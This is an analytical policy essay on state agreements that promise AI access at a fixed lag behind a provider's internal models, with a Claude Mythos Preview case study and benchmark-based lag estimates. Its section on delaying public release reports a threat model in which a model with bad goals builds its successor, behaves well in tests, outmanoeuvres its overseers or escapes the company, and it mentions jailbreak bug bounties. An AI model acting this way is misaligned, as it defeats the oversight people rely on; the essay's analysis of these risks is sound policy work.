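# Promising AI access at a fixed lag behind a provider's secret internal models

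## Why a promised lag depends on a model the recipient cannot see

Guaranteed access to AI is a proposed kind of agreement between states. The recipient gives up building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The provider, which may be an AI company or the state that controls one, makes a binding promise that the recipient may use its models on stated terms. These terms could include a promised lag, the longest time by which the recipient's model may trail the provider's best. Such a term is a problem because the provider may let only its own staff use its best model, and the recipient may not know that the model exists.

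### The bargain

Frontier development takes place mainly in the United States and China. A policy memo from Uppsala University (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for mid-sized economies. A country that adopts foreign systems exposes itself to service restrictions and "the selective withholding of frontier capabilities", while one that holds back risks falling irreversibly behind. The memo favours pooling resources among such countries to build their own models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes one such restriction from June 2026, when a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. G7 leaders were soon discussing an exemption for "trusted partners" (Rose, Rinke and Payne,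 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*).

The recipient gives up building its own frontier model, which would be expensive and perhaps out of reach anyway. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied democracies would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build a competitive one. Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

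The provider's benefit is that a rival holds back. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argue that sharing can make losing an AI race seem less bad. If the commitment is credible, a lagging state may do better by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by running a risky race. They also warn that sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because it narrows the gap and a state that had given up on the race may decide that it can win.

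A lag is a natural compromise between these pressures, because the provider keeps a lead and the recipient knows how large its disadvantage can get. How much a few months matter is an open question. Leicht's example in the interview was a new material that takes 24 months to reach the market in any case, so learning of it a few months late makes little difference. But as research and manufacturing speed up, Leicht expects the advantage of an early start to compound. A lag that is acceptable to a recipient in one year may be too long a few years later.

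### What the published proposals offer

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, has the most concrete terms, including a draft treaty. It models a joint project to build AGI on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Member states agree to stop frontier training outside the project by requiring the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations.

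Countries that stay outside can remain "in good standing" if they have "verifiably" not attempted such training and have not attacked members. In return they get a share of the profits, promises that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and the right to buy access to models that the project has "chosen to make open-access". That wording leaves the timing to the project. Deciding when to deploy a model takes two-thirds of the votes, 52% of which belong to the United States, and the treaty sets no deadline for the decision. The project could therefore use a model privately for years without breaching the treaty. The draft also includes a test of whether the recipient has shown restraint, but none of whether the provider is being candid. Forethought presents the text as work in progress, and in the annotated version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author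 reports becoming "more hesitant" about the whole idea.

Dennis and colleagues write more broadly about sharing the inputs to AI development, access to finished systems, and the money. For access, they consider lower running costs, government subsidies and lower prices in poorer countries. These options affect what a recipient pays, but not how old its model is. They warn that frontier states could renege and leave a country that had planned on the benefits more dependent than before. They conclude that "commitment and accountability mechanisms will likely be needed", but their access options include no such mechanism.

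In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that most countries should import frontier AI under government-backed framework agreements with the major developers, because ordinary subscription or API terms are usually not enforceable. Leicht wants the agreements to guard against rising prices, throttled supply and a complete cut-off. Leicht also lists failing to get the full-powered version of next year's system among the smaller annoyances. This is close to the problem of a lag, but the remedy Leicht offers is the freedom to switch vendors.

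None of the three proposals specifies a lag, and none explains how a recipient would check one.

### Counting the lag

Writers on AI governance disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company while outsiders also use them. It focuses instead on the work a model does, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, and reserves the term "unreleased models" for those outsiders cannot use.

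Internal deployment here means the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. This broad definition is safer for an access promise, because if the promise covered only models exclusive to the company, a provider could exclude a model by giving one friendly customer an account. The internal frontier is the most capable model a provider has deployed internally by a given date. The public frontier is the most capable model it has released for general use by that date.

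The promise can then be written as

A(t) ≥ F(t − L)

where A(t) is the capability of the recipient's best model at date t, F is the capability of the internal frontier, and L is the promised lag in calendar months. In words, the recipient's model today must be at least as good as the provider's best internal model of L months ago. Calendar months make a better unit than model generations, because the provider decides what to call a new generation.

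Let P(t) be the public frontier, and let h, the hidden lead, be the number of months by which the internal frontier runs ahead of it, so that P(t) = F(t − h). Suppose the recipient gets each public model d months after its release. Then

A(t) = P(t − d) = F(t − h − d)

and its real lag is h + d. A recipient that stays L months behind the public frontier is L + h months behind the internal one. The provider keeps its promise only if h + d is no greater than L.

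Suppose the promised lag, L, is 3 months, and the provider uses a model internally for h = 1.5 months before releasing it. (This is close to the six weeks for which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it.) The provider's staff start using the model on 1 March, the public gets it in mid-April, and the recipient gets it in mid-July. The provider should have given the recipient access by 1 June. Someone measuring from the public release date would find a lag of exactly three months, but the true lag is 4.5 months, 50% longer than promised.

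If L = 1 and h is still 1.5, the deadline for the same model is 1 April, two weeks before its public release. The provider then breaks its promise even if it gives the recipient every public model on release day, and can keep it only by supplying models before they are public. If h were half a month, same-day access would satisfy the promise with time to spare. The recipient cannot tell these cases apart, because in both it receives a new model on every release day.

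If the lag were measured from the public frontier instead, anyone could check the dates, but the provider would control them and could keep its promise by releasing less. The main reason it might do so, described in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), is that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. Stix and colleagues expect companies to gradually reduce outside releases for this reason, and think some systems may only ever be used internally. In Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. That is a small group and these are only expectations, but the incentive to keep models internal does not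 depend on the survey.

Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is an extreme case. As of mid-2026 it had never released a model, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*. If it had promised access at a fixed lag behind its public frontier, it would not have had to hand over anything. To be worth much, the promise therefore has to refer to the internal frontier, which the recipient cannot see.

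### Existence, capability and start date

A recipient can tell whether a deadline has passed only if it knows that a model exists, how capable it is and when its internal use began. A provider can exploit the recipient's ignorance of any of these.

If the provider never mentions a model, the recipient has no date to count from. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* says that OpenAI kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. If OpenAI had promised someone access at a three-month lag, and its staff had been using o1 throughout, it would have been in breach for seven of those months with no outward sign. Redwood Research adds that companies now release models fairly soon after finishing them because of competition. This is only partly reassuring, because an access bargain is meant to persuade would-be competitors to stop, which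 could weaken that pressure. A state that makes the promise on behalf of its companies may not know about the model either. In the America First Policy Institute's reading, the voluntary federal testing scheme of June 2026 applies only to models that companies plan to release, so the US government could break a promise without knowing it.

A recipient may also know that a model exists but misjudge how good it is. One researcher in the survey by Field and colleagues expected companies to hold back their large base models and sell cheaper models distilled from them, meaning smaller models trained on the large ones' outputs. The America First Policy Institute describes Fable 5 as Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that staff inside companies often work with "helpful-only" versions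 that comply with any request. Because there are honest safety reasons for differences like these, a provider could use them as cover for a downgrade, and a recipient that gets a weaker version has to work out why it is weaker.

Identical models can perform differently. Charnock and colleagues point out that using more computation while a model runs can raise its effective capability far beyond what its training would suggest. A provider could hand over the same model on time but give its own staff's copies much more time to compute. The ≥ in the formula therefore depends on an unstated agreement about how to measure capability and how much computing power each side's model gets during the measurement.

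The start date is the easiest of the three to fudge, since internal use has no obvious first day. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release. OpenAI reported spending six months before the release on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration. A provider could count from the end of training, from the first tests by staff or from the day most employees had access. Charnock and colleagues find the same difficulty in designing reports on internal models, because companies keep retraining and redeploying these systems, so there may be no clear moment when a report falls due. Each month the declared start date is late adds a month to the real lag. If L is 3 and the date is one month late, the recipient waits four months, though on paper the lag is three. This gains the provider less than hiding the model outright,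 but it is harder for the recipient to catch because everything else in the declaration is true.

### Knowing and proving

Economists who study contracts distinguish what a party can observe from what it can prove in court. An employer may see that a consultant is making little effort but be unable to prove it to a judge. The employer then cannot enforce a clause about effort in court and has to rely on what it can do alone, such as not hiring the consultant again.

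In the example with a one-month lag, the recipient cannot observe the breach, so it will not complain or retaliate, and it will go on honouring its own side of the deal. If an engineer at the company tells the recipient's embassy about the hidden model, or the recipient's intelligence service finds out, the recipient will know about the breach but cannot name its source. The provider will deny everything, and other governments cannot distinguish a cheated state from one that wants an excuse to restart its own programme. Leicht describes a similar case, in which a supplier that is short of computing power or wants leverage throttles a customer's access. As with oil, exporters "can always feign substantive constraints". The customer notices that the service has got worse but cannot show whether the shortage is real.

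Proof requires a record that outsiders can examine and trust. Charnock and colleagues concede that without access to the internal models and the systems around them, outsiders can confirm little beyond what a developer chooses to disclose. They nonetheless think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published reports create a written record that regulators can later use against them. That may well be right for safety reporting, where an honest entry leads to some embarrassment or a harder conversation with the regulator. It seems much less likely to hold for a promised lag, where an honest entry sets the date on which the company must give a foreign state access to a model as good as its best.

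The provider's duty is also harder to check than the recipient's. A recipient that secretly trained a model above Forethought's threshold would need a very large data centre, which other states can look for. Checking the provider's compliance depends on dates and test results in a company's internal files. Proof of a breach may also come too late to be of much use to the recipient. The natural remedy is to resume building, but at Leicht's rate, which he describes as a rough guess, a breach discovered after two years would have added about $400 billion to the $500 billion cost.

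## Claude Mythos Preview: six weeks of internal use before the announcement

Anthropic published the date its staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, so this case shows how a promised lag would have worked with real dates. Even knowing that date, a provider and a recipient would have had many points to dispute.

### What outsiders knew at each date

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, gives 24 February 2026 as the start of internal use. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, a step it had not taken with earlier models. An early version passed the check.

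Anthropic did not announce the model's internal use at the time. Its February Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, discussed no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. A recipient that relied on the report would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most capable internal model.

The public learned of the model by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that a draft announcement had been left in an unsecured, searchable data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Fortune read the draft, and two security researchers located and reviewed the documents. Anthropic blamed "human error" in the set-up of its publishing software. According to the draft, the model had finished training and scored far above Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning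 and cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model and that some "early access customers" already had it.

That was day 30 of internal use. From the article, a recipient could have learned that the model existed and roughly how good it was, but not when internal use began. A recipient that counted 90 days from the article would have expected access on 24 June, a month too late. It might also have wondered whether it was owed one model or two, since the draft used both "Claude Mythos" and "Capybara", apparently for the same thing.

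On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published the system card, which includes the February start date. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restrict the model to cybersecurity work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the internal period at "at least six weeks" and takes the start date from the system card. A recipient would also have had to take the provider's word for the date, even though it was precise.

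Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, on 9 June (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). That was 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview.

### A 90-day promise on these dates

Suppose Anthropic had promised a state access within 90 days. The deadline depends on which event starts the clock.

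| Clock starts at | Date | Access due | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 24 February | 25 May | 90 |
| Announcement | 7 April | 6 July | 132 |
| General release | 9 June | 7 September | 195 |

A 90-day lag behind the internal frontier has to be counted from the start of internal use. On 25 May, the deadline by that count, ordinary customers could not yet buy any Mythos-class model. If the recipient had depended on general release, Anthropic would have missed the deadline by 15 days, even if it had given the recipient access the moment Fable 5 launched.

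If the lag were counted from the announcement, the same launch would have been 27 days early. If it were counted from general release, Anthropic could have kept the recipient waiting until September. By then, its own staff would have had such a model for more than twice the promised lag. The recipient would also have been behind the public, because Anthropic published the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

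### Which version, which model, whose access

Defining the promise by capability partly answers an objection Anthropic could have raised, that the 24 February version was unfinished and the 90 days should start when staff got the finished model. According to the system card, the company saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and most of the card's test results come from the last one. Under the capability definition, the recipient should get a model as good as the 24 February version on 25 May, and a model as good as each better snapshot 90 days after staff received that snapshot. If, hypothetically, staff had first used the final snapshot on 24 March, a model of that quality would have been due on 22 June.

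The recipient would need a date and a set of test scores for every snapshot, which is much more for the provider to declare than one date per model. The difference in quality between snapshots may have been small in this case. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot for some of its biology tests and judged that snapshot's risk-relevant capabilities comparable to those of the released model, but this may not have been the version staff received in February.

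Anthropic reports that early internal versions took some problematic actions, which is also a decent safety reason for not handing one over. A sensible clause would let the provider supply a later, safer version if it is at least as capable and arrives on time.

The next dispute would be over whether Fable 5 satisfies the promise, since it is a different model from Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model, with extra safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Mythos 5 is in most cases "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview, and it costs less than half as much. Mythos 5 scores 161.3 on Anthropic's own index of general capability, and the best Mythos Preview snapshot scores 158.9, with overlapping margins of error. If the promise is about capability, it shouldn't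 matter that the model is new, and on average the recipient would have lost nothing by getting Fable 5.

The recipient would have lost some capability in particular fields. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users are notified each time, so the recipient could at least have seen the downgrade. But those sessions may be the ones a government cares about most. On cybersecurity tasks Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of both at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. A recipient that wanted to find flaws in its own power grid's software would still have been waiting after 9 June. The parties would have to agree in advance whether "as good as" means on average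 or in each field.

The length of the hidden lead depends on whether the access Anthropic gave its partners in April counts as release. If it does, the lead was six weeks, or perhaps less, since some customers had the model by 26 March. If release means general use, the lead reached 15 weeks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the notes blog of AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, takes the stricter view that a limited external deployment is not a public one. When the essay appeared, about four months after 24 February, Fable 5 had already launched and been affected by the June export directive, but the essay still counted Mythos as unreleased.

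A recipient has more reason to care about its own access than about other customers' access. Suppose a recipient country's cybersecurity agency had joined Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic could have claimed to deliver 48 days early, even though the country's universities, hospitals and firms would have had no access and the agency could have used the model for only one purpose. An access promise therefore has to name the users and the permitted uses as well as the date.

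OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised the same difficulty in September. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company limited the first phase to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities. A recipient could reasonably have disputed whether the release date was the start of that phase or the day anyone could sign up.

### Internal use of other models

According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI also used GPT-4 internally during the six months it spent testing the model before its launch in March 2023. Under a 90-day promise, the recipient should have had access about three months before the public did.

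The same guide suggests that such periods have since become shorter, citing GPT-5's "just three weeks of safety testing by contractors". This is weak evidence because, according to a footnote in the guide, the three weeks cover only the pre-release access given to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for much longer. A recipient could infer only that GPT-5 existed at least three weeks before its release, and could not tell whether a provider had kept comfortably within a promised lag or exceeded it by months.

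The system cards of later models describe internal use in some detail, but dates are harder to find. Anthropic's researchers and engineers used Mythos 5 extensively in their daily work before its release, and its card analyses a sample of 886 such uses of a nearly final version. The card calls this time a "pre-release period" but gives no start date in its passages on this work. The start date matters for the 90-day example because, if Mythos 5 was already better than Mythos Preview in, say, early May, a second 90-day period began before the first had ended.

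For Fable 5.1, a recipient could have roughly estimated the length of internal use from the model's knowledge cutoff, the point at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the cutoff as June 2026. Staff can't have used a model trained on June's data before June, so they probably used that version internally for three months at most. The estimate is loose, since staff may have used an earlier snapshot trained on older data. A recipient also couldn't make this estimate until the company published the cutoff, which is too late to enforce a deadline before release.

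OpenAI deliberately disclosed Astra before releasing it. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) named Astra as an upcoming model and said that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level of its risk scale. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that level on 1 September, and OpenAI began the release two days later. A recipient would have had almost four weeks' notice that the model existed and was exceptionally strong in one field.

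It would have lacked the start date. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted period followed by broader availability to staff as a coding agent, but gives no date for either stage. A promise that counts from "internal use" would need to specify which stage starts the count. Counting from the restricted stage protects the recipient better, because a small research team with a much stronger model may gain more from it than a whole company using it for routine work.

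### The dispute over delaying public release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for safety reasons. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that such delays may do more harm than good unless the company also slows development and internal use. The argument is tentative and starts from the ways an AI system might take control, either against people's wishes or on behalf of a small group.

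In the simplified version, a company uses a model internally for AI research, and that model helps build a more capable successor. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If that earlier model had bad goals and ran the research by itself, testing the successor before its public release comes too late. According to the essay, holding the successor back indefinitely is unlikely to work either, because a system that capable might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrain it or escape from the company. Competition would also push the company to release it.

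The essay argues that delaying public release also does harm. A wider gap between internal and public models leaves the public and governments with less understanding of what AI can do, and concentrates power in the few organisations that have the best systems. It also leaves outside safety researchers with weaker models to study and work with. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay favours public release before companies use them for that research. Under such a rule, the hidden lead would be zero or less, and a recipient could check a promised lag against public release dates.

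How far these concerns apply to Mythos Preview is debatable. Anthropic judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that it could not dramatically speed up AI research. If that was right, the danger of a flawed model building its own successor was still limited in spring 2026. The concern about public understanding did apply, because for a month hardly anyone outside the company knew that such a model existed. Both concerns grow as models do more of the research.

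The main argument for delay is that it limits misuse. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Releasing it to everyone in February would have given attackers this ability at the same time as defenders. Anthropic used the interval to let defenders use the model first while it built safeguards. The safeguards were apparently worth building, since outside participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute did make some progress towards one in a short trial.

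In an exercise on plant disease, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to two-person teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. In 16 hours, the teams produced plans that expert graders thought would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. The task was defensive, but the same help could be useful to someone designing a biological weapon, which is another reason for caution.

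The essay replies that the risk of catastrophe from Mythos-level models is quite low, and that its author would have released Mythos soon after training. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over one to five years is unclear. The disagreement is partly about the size of the harm. A wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals would be far less severe than a global catastrophe but still a good reason to wait a few months.

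Anthropic took 105 days from first internal use to get a Mythos-class model ready for the public, so a 90-day promise would have come due before the safeguards against misuse were finished. Anthropic could have missed the deadline, handed over a model with weaker safeguards, or given the recipient the kind of vetted access that its Glasswing partners had. Vetted access looks like the best of these options, since a government can screen its own users far better than a company can screen the public. It works less well if the provider suspects that those users include the government's own hackers.

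Providers also fear helping their rivals, who can use a released model in their own research or train on its outputs. Fable 5's safeguards divert requests that look like attempts to copy the model through its outputs or to build frontier models. Anthropic says it worries that it might speed up developers who take fewer precautions, but the safeguards also protect its commercial lead. The AI Futures essay calls the acceleration of AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release and suggests that blocks like these could reduce it.

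This objection should be weaker when the recipient has given up frontier development, because such a recipient would lose little if the provider blocked these requests. The provider might still want to monitor the recipient's accounts in case a third country used them to copy the model. Anthropic already keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks. A foreign ministry may well hesitate to send its work through a system monitored this way, since that could expose some of its secrets.

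OpenAI has slowed some internal work along with release. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused some frontier training, including work on Astra and its successors, while it strengthened its controls (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). A pause like this disadvantages a recipient less than a delay in release alone, because the provider's internal frontier doesn't advance while the recipient waits. The provider would still have to meet its deadlines for models that its staff were already using.

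## Estimating the hidden lead from public releases and test scores

When a provider does not say when it began using a model internally, a recipient has to rely on public evidence such as release dates, test scores and the company's announced results. Researchers already use release dates and scores to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The same method would show how far a recipient's model trails the public frontier, but the distance from there to the internal frontier is much harder to estimate.

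### How Epoch AI measures a lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.00, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158.22.

Epoch calculates the lag for each day in a period, then averages the results. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the overall record-holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured.

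On 1 May 2026, for example, the strongest open-weight model with an index score was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.60. It scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.45), which Google released on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 would not have matched the frontier after 17 November, so it was at least 165 days behind, or almost five and a half months.

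But the scores are estimates, and a difference of two points may be due to chance. Epoch allows for this with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates every model's score. It does this many times, and treats the open model as having caught up if it beats the other model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Suppose Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, in 6% of the recalculations, but beat each later record-holder in fewer than 5%. The search would stop at 4 February, the day before the next stronger models came out, and the lag would shrink from 165 days to 86.

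Epoch found an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would make the lag six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch's daily figure is close to the measure needed for an access promise. It is roughly the smallest L for which A(t) ≥ F(t − L), with released models in place of internal ones. The parties would have to choose a statistical rule in advance, since on these data the choice changes the estimated lag by two months. The 5% rule favours the provider, because the recipient's model passes unless it is clearly worse. An average would also favour the provider, because a promised lag is a maximum for every day. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so a four-month average can include days when it is much longer.

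### Why other estimates differ

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales them so that 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about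 twelve times V4 Pro's.

The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement with DeepSeek. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, and was one point behind on a public set of hard science questions. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that are mostly kept from the public, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

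This pattern extends beyond DeepSeek. Across 17 benchmarks, the best open models trail by roughly 8–10 months where the questions are private and 4–6 months where they are public. The gap may be smaller on public questions because they can end up in a model's training data, or because developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Epoch says its own figure is, if anything, too low because of such adjustments.

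A provider that owed a recipient a model as good as last quarter's internal one could exploit this by supplying a weaker model tuned to well-known tests, and every published score would still be accurate. Private tests are a better check, but a closed model runs on the provider's computers, so using the tests even once reveals the questions to the provider.

The estimated lag also depends on the date it is counted from. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5 starts from that model's release in August. Epoch would start from the last day before a significantly better model came out, which by scores alone was in November at the latest. For a model exactly as good as GPT-5, Epoch's method would give a lag of about five months instead of more than eight. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and these too were roughly eight months apart. Epoch's coverage also differs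 from CAISI's because it scores only models with enough public results, and its May data had no score for V4 Pro.

Finally, lags differ by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its findings, puts the lag in cyber skills at 6–7 months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. For its predecessor GLM-5.2, released in June, CAISI instead found a shorter lag in cyber skills than overall: the model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from the previous December, but similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. The lag within this one field was therefore 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

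### Adding the hidden lead

All of these estimates measure the lag behind released models. CAISI compared models that were "publicly released", and Epoch warns that its figure may be too low because leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag behind the internal frontier is the estimated lag plus h, the hidden lead. The last column below adds six weeks for h, which is how long Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it.

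| Measured by | Models and skills | Months behind released models | With six weeks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models, general, January–May 2026 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 | 7.5–8.5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general | 8 | 9.5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | 6 | 7.5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 | 5.5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4–7 | 5.5–8.5 |

A recipient can also use these totals to decide whether a promise is worth having, because it can download open models without promising anything in return. By Epoch's general figure, access at a six-month lag would be slightly worse than using open models. By CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, it would put the recipient three and a half months ahead of them.

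The correction is larger, relative to the lag, for a recipient close to the public frontier. A recipient that had Opus 4.6 on 1 May 2026 and relied on Anthropic alone would have been 16 days behind by public dates, because Anthropic released its next, slightly better public model, Opus 4.7, on 16 April. But Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the real lag was at least 67 days. If Anthropic had promised a lag of no more than 30 days, it would have appeared to be keeping that promise when it had already been in breach for more than a month.

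A hidden lead is hard to convert into index points that a test could reveal, because the rate of improvement varies. At eight points per four months, or two a month, six weeks would be worth almost 3 points. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart, differ by 8.22 points, or just under one point a month. At that rate, six weeks is worth only 1.3 points.

The first rate is too high mainly because Epoch allowed for chance in its four-month lag but not in its 8-point gap. With the stricter six-month lag, the rate falls to 1.3 points a month. Most of the remaining excess probably comes from counting back to the last day an old record stood instead of the day the model that set it was released.

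At any of these rates, six weeks of average progress is a small difference to detect. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 spans more than ten points, from 155.43 to 165.84. Comparing two models on the same tests is more precise than this range suggests, and one new model can bring several months' progress at once. Still, a recipient allowed to test an internal model might be unable to prove that it was ahead of the public one by six weeks of progress. In practice nobody outside the company can run the tests, so the index cannot provide a value for h.

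### Results announced from unreleased models

Companies sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (16 October 2026) solved an old puzzle about the elliptic curves used in digital signatures. The US standards of 2000 define these curves using "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation, and some cryptographers wondered whether they concealed a weakness. The usual story was that an employee had produced the seeds from a joke sentence.

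*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to "an internal research version of Claude" that October, without mentioning the joke. The model took less than half an hour to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that he wrote a separate version of the algorithm to confirm the result.

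A recipient learns from this that an unreleased model exists and can solve at least this problem. The model is probably stronger than the public ones, since anyone could have tried those on the puzzle while the bounty was open, though perhaps nobody tried hard. Outsiders can check the answer, but they have to trust Anthropic that a model found it. That is less of a concern here than elsewhere, because a provider that owes access has little reason to exaggerate what its secret models can do.

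The recipient also learns the latest date internal use could have begun. Anthropic's team claimed the bounty on 15 October, so under a 90-day promise a model at least this capable would be due by 13 January 2027. If staff had been using the model since August, the provider would have owed the recipient access in November, but the recipient could not have shown that.

A second announcement suggests an earlier date, but not an exact one. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Anthropic had used "an unreleased, internal research model" to find critical flaws "over the past few months". If that means two months, a 90-day deadline would fall on 25 November. If it means four, the deadline had passed on 25 September. It is also unclear whether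 this was the model that solved the seed puzzle. A recipient could reasonably suspect a breach at this point and ask for the date, but the announcement would not prove that a breach had occurred.

The cryptography findings of 5 December 2026 are stronger evidence of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, so the findings are new mathematics about systems that specialists have spent years trying to break. The statement also shows that both companies had such models by early December.

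The companies dated the work only to "recent months" and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They had good reason, since details could help attackers before websites and banks switch to newer standards. But a recipient needs at least part of that timeline to work out its deadline. The US government heard about the findings first and advised on what to disclose and when. If the United States were the provider, it would know about the models and have a strong security argument for withholding the dates.

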